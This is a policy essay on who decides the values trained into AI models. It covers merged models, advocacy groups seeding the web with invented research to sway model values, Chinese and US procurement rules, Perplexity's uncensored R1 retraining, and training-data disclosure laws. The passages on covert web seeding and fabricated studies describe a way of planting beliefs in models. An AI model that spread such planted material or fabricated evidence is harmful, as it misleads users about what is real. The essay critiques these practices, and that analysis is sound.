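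The label declaring a model's values can also get lost when people combine models, even if nobody intends to deceive. Featherless' *Tankie-DPE-12B-SFT-v2* (2026) describes a larger model aligned with Marxism-Leninism ("tankie" is slang for a hardline communist). Other hobbyists have merged its weights with those of non-political models. One recipe, hosted by FriendliAI, gives Tankie a weight of 20 per cent in the middle layers of another model and leaves the early and late layers unchanged. Its creator hoped for "a hint of Tankie's character" in the model's deeper reasoning. FriendliAI's *Vesper-Zenith-12B* lists Tankie among the five models merged to make it. It is unknown whether any of the politics survives this mixing. A careful user can find Tankie in the list, but the name "Vesper-Zenith" gives no hint of it, and the list for a further merger might leave it out.

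### Advocates as a counterweight

Almost everyone who adds value-laden data claims to be correcting an imbalance. CaML says there is too little text about animals, and Parscale says Clock Tower X is correcting Iranian falsehoods. Developers make this argument too. According to 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*, Meta was trying to counter a left-leaning bias when it released the open-weight Llama 4.

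These complaints can be justified. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in open training sets. But an imbalance is relative to an idea of the right balance, and people have different ideas of it. Wikipedia goes by the prominence of views in reliable sources, a politician might go by public opinion, and CaML goes by how much it thinks animals matter. The Daughters of the Confederacy also believed they were correcting books that were unjust to the South. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of information may differ between political sides, so giving each side an equal share could mean training on more misinformation.

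An imbalance is therefore a good reason to bring a developer evidence and offer it data, but a poor reason to plant the data without asking. If every group planted its own correction, the result would depend largely on the groups' budgets, and CaML's is tiny next to what Israel pays Clock Tower X.

### Invented evidence for a good cause

CaML's defenders could say that people have always taught children kindness with made-up stories, and that the aim is a kinder model, not a set of beliefs about foxes in Singapore. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also argue that a model may act on the documents even if it identifies them as made up. If it predicts that such training makes AI systems compassionate, the best way to imitate a system trained this way is to be compassionate.

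This leaves out the user. The documents consistently present concern for welfare as a route to greater efficiency and innovation. In a footnote, Brazilek and Tidmarsh concede that compassion and efficiency conflict once an organisation has made all the improvements that serve both, although they think many organisations have not reached that point. A model that learned only that the two go together could tell a farmer that an expensive change to a barn will pay for itself. A more powerful model might be no more likely to reject the idea, since in the research they cite on teaching models fictional facts, the training worked at least as well on more powerful models.

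Unlike a fable, these documents can be mistaken for real research. Burtt describes Green's scale of ways to pass on beliefs, which places instruction well within teaching, indoctrination at its edge, and propaganda and lying outside it. Fabricating a study counts as lying, even when the person doing it is right about animals. Advocates have honest alternatives such as storytelling, which made two small models more favourable to animals in CaML's own experiments. CaML could test whether fiction labelled as fiction would work as well as fake research.

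### Leaving contested values out

A cautious developer might prefer to teach only values that everyone shares. Michael Hand has proposed something similar for schools, using a rational procedure to find the moral standards that teachers can robustly justify. *Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education* objects that Hand's procedure fails by its own standards and could lead teachers to indoctrinate students by accident.

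Dahlbeck is less worried about that risk. Following the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, Dahlbeck argues that human reason is too weak to resist hatred and jealousy unaided, so education must protect the community even if that takes some indoctrination. This is a fair argument for training a model firmly against cruelty or fraud without first persuading each user. It doesn't justify letting one faction in a dispute train its views into a model, because each side would claim that its own victory serves the common good.

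Silence on disputed subjects has drawbacks too. Fisher and colleagues point out that taking no position tends to favour the stronger side, and that a model that refuses political questions could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. A developer also can't remove every contested view from trillions of tokens of other people's writing.

A developer could, however, separate a value from its disputed applications. Most people agree that needless cruelty to animals is wrong, but they disagree about whether an assistant should bring up insect welfare when a farmer asks how to spray for aphids. The developer could train the shared value into the model and let users turn such advice on or off with an instruction. CaML's test gives credit for raising the subject unasked, so a developer that trained a model to score well on it would also settle the disputed question.

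### Approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues conclude that political neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it. They argue that even moderation is a political position, and that nobody can fully verify another person's intentions or foresee all the consequences of an answer. They describe eight approximations. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related facts without taking a side, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias. Across all its answers, a system can treat every user alike, mirror each user's politics, or come with documentation of its leanings. The eighth is a market in which users can choose among systems with different biases.

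None of these approaches is safe on its own. Treating users alike means that a model M gives about the same answer to a question x whatever background information it has about the user, or M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L) for two sets of information K and L. A model that praised one party to everybody would pass that test. Mirroring users could reinforce their prejudices. A market of openly biased models needs variety and honest labels, but Fisher and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most models leaned towards liberal views, and a Marxist adapter with 11 monthly downloads does little to change that.

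Labels also don't cancel a biased model's influence. Fisher and colleagues cite experiments in which biased models influenced the political decisions even of people who knew about the bias. Disclosure is still worth having because it lets users avoid a model or look for another view.

The researchers also tested how four models of the time handled political questions. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3 per cent of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21 per cent and Llama 3.3 on 8 per cent. GPT-4o's lead is uncertain because it also labelled the answers, including its own, and agreed with human annotators only 75 per cent of the time on a small sample. To score the answers, the researchers had to decide that questions about human rights deserve a direct answer and questions about political opinions deserve several. That decision is reasonable,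 but it is also a judgement about which values are contested.

Pavel thinks philosophers talk about indoctrination to avoid such judgements, when the real question is what schools should teach. The objection applies to the five questions too. They can expose a hidden sponsor or a fake study without anyone having to decide who is right about Gaza or meat, but they can't determine what a developer should do with an honest, well-sourced and openly declared dataset that half its users would hate.

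### Where the comparison with books breaks down

A reviewer can read a schoolbook in a few days and point to the sentence that is wrong, but nobody can read billions of training documents. A reviewer could check a donated dataset of a few thousand documents for invented studies, but may still not learn what beliefs a model would pick up from it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, models picked up a belief from training replies that hardly ever named it.

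Web seeding is also much less certain to have an influence than a textbook is. Every pupil who does the reading will see a paragraph in a compulsory textbook, but a web page may never enter a training set, or may make no difference if it does, so many attempts at web seeding must fail. By Burtt's reasoning, a failed attempt at indoctrination isn't indoctrination, but a developer would be unwise to wait for proof of success before blocking the source.

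An AI developer's agreement carries less authority than a school board's. Texans could vote out the majority that approved their history standards, but the users of an open-weight model didn't elect its developer, and they may know the person who retrained it only by a username. But anyone with the skill and hardware can retrain an open model, whereas a school district can't easily rewrite its textbook.

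Schoolbooks are also written for children, who have to attend the lesson and are still learning to weigh evidence. This justifies stricter rules than for material aimed at adults. There is nothing wrong with an adult downloading Comrade-ai-2 out of curiosity, but a school could not defend using it as its only history book. Chatbots fall between these cases because their users include children, and many adults use whichever model a company has built into its product without knowing which one it is.

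Users can ask a chatbot for the other side of an argument, which readers can't do with a textbook, but they have to suspect a slant before they think of asking. Two users who ask different questions may also never see the same evidence of a slant, whereas every parent who opens a slanted textbook can see the same page.

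## Who has a claim to decide which values go in?

Suppose a livestock federation offered developers thousands of accurate, well-sourced articles in favour of intensive farming, with its name on every one. Many users would still not want their chatbot to learn from them. Developers, governments, advocacy groups, people who retrain models and the general public could all claim a say in whether models are trained on them.

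People who claim a say in a model's values may be claiming different powers: to propose, to accept or to forbid. Proposing means offering data to a developer and arguing for it, accepting means putting data into a particular model, and forbidding means stopping other people from doing so. In North Carolina, the Daughters of the Confederacy could only propose, and they needed the textbook commission to accept. Web seeding is objectionable largely because it merges proposing with accepting. Whoever plants the pages is trying to make the developer's decision without the developer noticing.

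### Developers

A developer can't avoid choosing values, because it has to choose training data. It also takes the blame when a model misbehaves, and it can keep the documents, examples and scoring consistent, which a committee of outsiders would find hard. Anthropic makes a similar argument in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to trust it more than the businesses and individuals who use the model, because Anthropic trains Claude and bears the main responsibility for it. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed by default and to keep its opinions to itself, as most professionals do with the public.

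Being responsible for a product doesn't give a company the right to settle other people's disagreements. A textbook publisher is responsible for errors in its books, but Texas does not let publishers decide what children should learn. Nobody elected Anthropic, and it has a commercial interest in a model that offends few customers.

Anthropic could reply that it has published its principles, so anyone can criticise them, and that dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. This is fair for a closed model, since Anthropic can also revise the principles and retrain Claude. The argument is weaker for an open-weight model, because the developer can't revise the copies already in circulation.

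### Governments

Citizens can vote out an elected government, but not a developer or a charity, and governments already decide what schools teach. However, a government that controls what chatbots say about it can shield itself from the voters who are supposed to judge it. The US Supreme Court made a similar point in 1943, writing that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox" when it ruled that schools could not force children to salute the flag.

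The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the Core Socialist Values, twelve ideals that the Communist Party promotes, from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendship. The same article prohibits content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the nation's image, and officials could apply the second ban to almost any serious criticism. Providers must also use lawfully obtained training data, improve its truth, objectivity and diversity, and explain its sources to inspectors who ask.

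The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Before collecting data from a website or supplier, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. The provider must check again after collection and then filter everything that remains. An assessor who reads at least 4,000 items of each type of data should find at least 96 per cent of them acceptable.

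Illegal and unhealthy content covers 29 kinds of risk. Many of them, such as sex discrimination and breaches of privacy, would concern regulators anywhere. But the list starts with violations of the core values, including harm to the national image. The rule could therefore exclude a foreign newspaper's whole archive from the training data if one article in fifteen contained such violations. Waight and colleagues suspected that models portray governments more favorably when criticism is missing from their training data, and this rule would remove more of that criticism.

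A provider also cannot comply by making its model avoid politics. The standard requires a test with at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it has to answer, and the second set must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled output must be free of the listed risks.

The standard's English translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. Some of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

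China's rules for AI companions, which took effect in July 2026, now require the training data itself to comply with the core values, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A December 2025 draft also called for datasets to reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". In *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, Geopolitechs asked how a company could put that into practice.

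**The United States.** In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The order criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images. Russell Vought, the president's budget director, told agencies how to apply the principles in M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

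The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not slant answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet that last condition by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), its specifications or its test results.

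Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary card describing the model, the wider system or the data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

For riskier uses, such as a public-facing chatbot, an agency can ask for more information, including the system prompt, the results of political bias tests, or an account of any training that affected factual accuracy. It can also ask about training carried out abroad, changes made to satisfy a foreign government, and any fine-tuning by a vendor that did not build the model. The memorandum does not call for vendors to hand over the training data.

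These rules bind developers only through federal purchasing. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, and a developer that ignores both principles can still sell to everyone else. If a vendor breaches its contract and doesn't fix the breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the memorandum forbids no particular model, but calls it the most significant federal regulation of AI so far because the federal government is the world's largest buyer.

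| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Anyone offering generative AI to the mainland public | Vendors selling language models to federal agencies |
| What the rules demand | Content and data that fit the core values | Truthful answers and no hidden partisan slant |
| Control over training data | Limits for each source, filtering and inspection | Summaries, with more detail on request |
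| Main penalty | Suspension of the service | Loss of the contract |
| Expiry | None | December 2027 for the memorandum, unless the budget director extends it |

China is using the power to forbid, while the United States is mostly using the power to accept, and only for models that its own agencies will use, much as a school district chooses its own books. The American approach is much easier to defend. Still, the order names just one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion, which its supporters would call fairness. A neutrality rule isn't very neutral when its only example is the other side's position. Vought's memorandum restated the principle without that example.

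Neutrality has also proved hard to write into a contract. A clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) bars models from favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Taken literally, this would stop a model from disapproving of slavery. It would also rule out CaML's model if the model brought up animal welfare with an official who had asked about something else.

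A June 2026 draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, would have barred contractors from embedding ideological judgements through "training data selection, fine-tuning" and similar methods, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). ACT (2026), a technology trade group, objected that this could catch the ordinary, good-faith choices that go into building any model. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that the final clause drops the ban and requires only "reasonable efforts" to make models factual and objective. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its own choosing, and may suspend it at any time, so contractors have less idea than under the draft of what could lead to a suspension.

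The Pentagon kept the original wording. In October 2026, it sent its buyers template contract language for both principles and told them compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

Neither country's rules deal well with open-weight models. Vought's memorandum exempts models that an agency obtains under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should check them before use. When a contractor supplies such a model, it is unclear who should answer for its values. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes two companies' comments on the June draft. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control. Nvidia objected to placing the duties on the publisher of an open model, who may never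 handle government data.

Nvidia's point makes sense for data security but not for values, because the publisher may be the only party who knows what went into the training. Developers who claim the right to choose a model's values because they are its authors can't reasonably disclaim authorship once they have published the weights. The Energy Department's clause has a better rule for later changes, requiring a contractor that fine-tunes someone else's model to disclose, on request, what it changed and how the change is expected to affect bias.

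*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that GSA's final clause distinguishes open-weight models from "fully open" ones, whose training data and code are also public. Contractors need not pass on the rules about foreign control to suppliers of fully open models, but this exemption doesn't cover models with only public weights.

No government has a mandate from everyone who uses an open-weight model. China's measures cover only services offered to the mainland public, but a company that serves Chinese users and also publishes its weights will probably not train a second model for foreigners. A Kenyan who downloads Qwen may therefore get values that the Chinese government required. If they choose an American model instead, they may get values that the US government wanted in the models it buys, and they can't vote in either country.

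### Advocacy groups and donors

Animals can't vote, answer surveys or complain to a developer, and neither can people who haven't been born yet. If developers followed only the wishes of customers and voters, they would probably neglect both groups. Advocates can at least collect evidence and argue on their behalf, which is how CaML justifies its work on animal compassion.

But anyone can claim to speak for those who have no voice. A group opposed to abortion could say that it speaks for the unborn and use CaML's template with a few words changed. The beings that a group represents can't dismiss it for getting their interests wrong, but its donors can, so in practice it may answer to a few wealthy people. Donors also decide which causes can afford to produce data.

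The usual reply is that charities lobby parliaments and submit arguments to courts without being elected, and most people accept this because someone else makes the decision. Advocates for animals likewise need only the power to propose. CaML uses that power properly when it offers labs labelled stories that they can read and decline, but its web seeding bypasses the person who should decide.

A developer that accepts proposals should also ask who hasn't made one. It could invite livestock farmers to respond to a dataset on animal welfare, or pay for material from people who have no rich backers.

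### People who retrain and use models

In July 2026 more than 230 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models and everyone's freedom to modify them. That freedom includes changing a model's values, so people who dislike the values a developer or government has put in can change them without having to persuade either.

The American search company Perplexity did this in early 2025 with DeepSeek's R1, which avoided subjects that are sensitive in China. Perplexity named its version R1 1776, after the year of American independence. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and the company built a classifier to recognise questions about them in several languages. It selected 40,000 prompts with the classifier, discarded those containing personal information, and produced factual answers with step-by-step reasoning in R1's style.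 It then fine-tuned R1 on these prompts and answers and released the weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

eWeek gives an example of the difference, a question about Taiwan and Nvidia's share price. The original R1 declined to make a financial forecast and repeated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 analysed the risks, including the possibility that China would retaliate against American companies with export bans or cyberattacks.

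R1 1776 clearly answers some questions that R1 would not, but that doesn't show it is neutral. Perplexity's *R1 1776* says the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", and the company tested it on more than 1,000 examples, using human reviewers and AI judges. The test measured how often the model evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer, so a model could pass by giving frank answers with an American slant. To check for a slant, outsiders would need to see the replacement answers used in training, and The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* reports that the company did not reveal exactly where those answers came from.

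Retraining may also leave some of the old values in place. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) examined a smaller version of R1 1776. The uncompressed model resisted censorship, but a compressed copy again refused some questions in line with the Chinese government's position. Many people run compressed copies because these copies need less memory.

A more general objection is that most users will never retrain a model, so telling them they could is like telling a parent who dislikes a textbook to write another. Defenders can reply that one skilled person's version is available to everyone, as R1 1776 was. That helps only if users know the alternative exists and can tell what its maker changed.

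### The public

Developers could instead ask the people who will live with the model. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans used an online platform to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on them, contributing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the public's version overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and was about as good at mathematics and language.

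The participants fell into two groups with different outlooks, and the organisers kept only statements that both groups supported. They dropped a statement about prioritising marginalised communities and one about putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. This kind of process works well for finding shared values, but it does little to settle the contested values that lobbies fight over. The organisers also set the threshold for agreement, removed some statements and reworded others, so Anthropic and its partner still had considerable influence.

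A more recent case is Apertus, an open model that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published its weights, its code and the means to reconstruct its training data. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter, which draws on the country's traditions of neutrality, consensus and multilingualism. In post-training, an AI judge scored possible answers to controversial questions by how well they fitted the charter, and the team trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. In a small survey, Swiss residents overwhelmingly agreed with the charter's principles.

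Agreeing with a finished text gives people much less say than helping to write it, and hardly anyone would vote against a principle like respectful communication. The developers also trained Apertus on more than 1,000 languages, most of whose speakers have no connection with Switzerland. Still, a publicly funded team that publishes its principles along with its data gives citizens more to examine and challenge than most developers do.

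In a narrower effort in 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to difficult prompts, then compared their rankings with its own Model Spec. Where the two differed, OpenAI kept the power to decide whether to change the document, and it made some changes and declined others.

Critics can fairly say that 1,000 people are not the public and that a majority can be wrong or unkind. The organisers could reply that a company's policy team is even smaller and less representative. Nobody can fill a random sample with their supporters, which is also an advantage over the comment periods and hearings that the Gablers dominated in Texas.

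### Sharing the authority

In her 1987 book *Democratic Education*, the political philosopher Amy Gutmann argued against giving sole authority over schooling to the state, to parents, or to experts who try to stay neutral between ways of life. The state would impose a single idea of the good life, parents might keep their children from learning about any idea but their own, and neutral experts would leave out virtues that citizens may legitimately want to teach. She concluded that citizens, parents and professional educators should share the authority, within two limits. They may not exclude any child from an adequate education, and, under a principle she called nonrepression, they may not use schooling to stifle rational discussion of rival ideas about the good life and the good society.

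Nonrepression allows more than neutrality would. A developer could train a model to value honesty and tolerance, and even to hold a view on animals, as long as the model still explained the other side's case fairly. China's training-data standard fails this test because it removes the material a model could use to learn the other side's case. A campaign to train models never to mention slavery as a cause of the Civil War would also fail, however large the majority behind it. The limit also applies to companies and donors with no official power.

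Gutmann was writing about one society whose members could argue with each other and vote. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, starts from a world in which people disagree and share no government. In a 2020 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel argued that developers shouldn't look for the one true morality. They should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection. Gabriel suggested three places to look:

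- values that many moral traditions already share, such as human rights
- rules that people would choose without knowing their own position in society
- methods of combining many people's views, such as voting

In later work with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel added that developers owe a justification to everyone an AI system affects, and that a fair process might produce different principles for different settings.

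The livestock federation and CaML would never agree on how a chatbot should discuss farming. But if neither knew which side it would be on or how much money it would have, both would probably accept a rule that lets anyone offer truthful data under their own name and requires the developer to judge it by published criteria. They would not accept a rule that favoured whoever could afford the most websites.

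Gabriel's approach also has gaps. A consensus on human rights leaves out animals, so their advocates would need another way to be heard. And people who agree that a process is fair may still be furious about its result.

### A base model and a labelled derivative

Who has a claim to decide a model's values depends on how many people the model affects and how many of them chose it. A widely used base model passes its values on to derivatives and products whose users may not know its name. A labelled derivative such as Comrade-ai-2 mainly affects people who went looking for it.

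| Power | Widely used base model | Labelled derivative |
|---|---|---|
| To propose data | Anyone, under their own name | Anyone, under their own name |
| To accept it | The developer, by published principles and after asking the public; contested values stay out of the defaults where possible | Whoever retrains the model, who may choose contested values if the label says so |
| To forbid it | Legislatures and courts, for such things as fraud or illegal material, but not for a viewpoint | The same, though a school or an agency may refuse to use the model |

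For a base model, the developer should keep the final decision on what to accept, mainly because the alternatives are worse. A state with that power would be choosing how models describe the state itself, and a public vote on individual datasets would be unworkable. But the developer, like a school board and unlike an author, should have to give its reasons, and should prefer values that people on different sides of a dispute could live with. Under this rule, the developer could include the livestock federation's articles in the training data as one side of an argument, but not as the source of the model's default answer.

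The power to forbid needs the tightest limits. A ban on "ideological dogmas" depends on what the people in office consider a dogma, while a ban on planting data under a false identity or inventing studies applies equally to every cause. Like any customer, governments can still buy something else, though a customer as big as the US government should use that freedom with some restraint.

Most of the developer's duties don't apply to someone who makes a derivative model. That person can be as partisan as they like, provided the label is accurate and the evidence is real. R1 1776 does better on labeling than on evidence, because its page names the parent model and the purpose of the retraining, but outsiders can't check the answers it learned from.

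This freedom can end when a company builds a derivative into another product. If R1 1776 were built into a search engine, a phone or a school's homework helper, most users would not have chosen the model and might never see its label. The company would then owe them the same justification that a base model's developer owes, even if it had trained nothing itself.

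## What must be disclosed about training data, and can anyone check it?

When Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, neither California nor the European Union required it to publish anything about the answers it used for training. Both now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, California under Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) and the EU under its AI Act. The two laws deal mostly with copyright and personal data. A developer could comply with either without revealing that an interest group had supplied some of the text.

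### California's twelve topics

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and the duty to publish began on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), part of a public database of AI laws. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets online. The summary has to cover at least these topics:

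1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range
4. the types of data points
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
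9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. the period of collection
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation

The topic most likely to expose value-laden data is how the datasets further the system's purpose. To answer honestly, CaML would have to write that its documents are meant to make a model compassionate towards animals. But a company that trained on a livestock federation's articles could truthfully write that they improve the model's knowledge of agriculture. None of the topics covers who paid for the data to be written, or whether the supplier paid the developer to use it.

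The required level of detail is also unclear. Ervin Cohen & Jessup, a law firm, notes that the legislature replaced a stricter requirement to describe each dataset with one for a "high-level summary". The firm thinks a single summary covering all datasets arguably defeats the law's purpose, though some developers may claim it is enough. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data. OpenAI could have published the same description whether or not its data included the Pravda network's articles.

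AB 2013's definition of synthetic data may not cover CaML's documents. The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. CaML started from a template and four lists, with no real memos or abstracts for Gemini to imitate, and it is arguable whether those count as seed data. Even if the definition applies, the developer only has to disclose that it used synthetic data and may choose whether to explain its purpose.

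The law covers people who retrain open-weight models. A "developer" can be a single person, and the term includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use. Retraining and fine-tuning count if they materially change the system's functionality or performance. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law sets no numerical threshold for a material change. Someone who changed only a model's values could therefore claim to have changed neither its functionality nor its performance. CaML would find that hard to argue, because it advertises a large rise in its model's score on an animal-welfare test. The claim might succeed for someone who made a model slightly more patriotic and never tested it.

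The law is also unclear about how much of a retrained model's history the summary must cover. One passage refers to data "used by the developer to train" the system, and another to datasets "used in the development" of the system. For a company that builds a model from scratch, the two are nearly the same. For CaML, the first means a few thousand documents, while the second could include everything Meta used to train Llama, which CaML has never seen. Hobbyists who merge existing models, as some have done with the Marxist model Tankie, may use no training data of their own, so they would have nothing to summarise under the narrower reading.

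AB 2013 sets no penalties. Popular AI reports that California would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law, and that the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so.

### xAI's lawsuit

As the law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the state from enforcing it. xAI argued that the law is too vague, violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak, and violates the Fifth by taking the company's trade secrets without compensation.

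The outcome of a compelled-speech case often depends on how strictly the court examines the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. For commercial speech, courts often use an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test, from the case *Zauderer*, lets the state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

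On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between models, and he applied the intermediate test. xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, but the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that it could. He also rejected xAI's vagueness claim at this stage, noting that the company had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

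xAI argued that California was targeting training data to influence what xAI's models say. The judge found nothing in the law to support this. xAI had quoted a remark about biased data, which he traced to a trade union federation that backed the bill. He accepted that some people would use the summaries to avoid models with "perceived political biases in training datasets", and held that they were entitled to, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

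The trade-secret claim looks weaker. A trade secret must be valuable because competitors don't know it, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that complying would force it to reveal anything valuable. xAI has a stronger argument that the law covers models released before it existed, when developers could still expect to keep their sources secret. Another stronger argument is that the law has no exemption for trade secrets, whereas California's law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, lets companies redact them. In its appeal, xAI adds that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect.

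If California accepts vaguer summaries, its law is easier to defend, but people learn less from them.

On appeal, the state called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In July, several groups filed briefs supporting the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to an ingredient label and asked the court to apply the lenient test. The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, also supported the law. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that people need such information as citizens and not only as consumers. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that AI researchers told the court that undisclosed data can conceal personal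 information, illegal material and answers to the tests used to judge models.

OpenAI's summary of its training data is less specific than an ingredient label. A food company has to list nuts by name, but the summary gives little more than broad categories and a note that some of the data was purchased.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is reasonable because the law's list of required disclosures is "not limited to" its twelve topics. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. A win for xAI would only suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, because the appeal doesn't settle the constitutional claims. But the court's reasoning could affect other proposals, including a bipartisan bill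 in Congress that would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set rules on training-data disclosure.

### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the model's training content. This includes providers of free and open-source models, which are exempt from some of the Act's other duties. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary must cover data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, but not pages that a model only retrieves while answering.

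The template has a section of general information, a list of data sources and a section on processing, such as the removal of illegal content. It requires more detail about some sources than others, and it leaves out details that would help someone find value-laden data.

A provider must list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it scraped, by amount of content. Small firms must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The Pravda network's sites published an average of about 24,000 articles each in 2024, so they might be listed. Clock Tower X's small websites could easily be left out. The list would not name a domain's sponsor, because the label required by the US law on foreign agents stays on the website.

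**Private datasets.** If a provider gets a dataset from a third party without a commercial licence, it has to name the dataset only if the dataset's existence is already public. Otherwise it can give a general description. If a lobby quietly gave a developer a collection of articles, the developer would not have to name it.

For synthetic data, the provider must name the AI model that wrote the text, or describe it if it isn't on the market. The provider doesn't have to publish the instructions it gave the model. A summary of CaML's documents would therefore mention Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but could leave out the request for "realistic statistics".

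Most people who retrain an open-weight model have no duty to publish anything, because the duty applies only to those who change the model so much that they become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, that normally takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and CaML's main experiment added 5.12 million tokens of documents, about a millionth of the threshold. Training can change a model's values and still be far too small to trigger the duty. Those who exceed the threshold report only the data they added and name the model they started from, which is a sensible way to divide the work.

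Models released since 2 August 2025 need a summary from the day they go on the market, and older ones have until 2 August 2027. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone many of its other duties, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to keep their summaries complete, current and consistent with their other documents.

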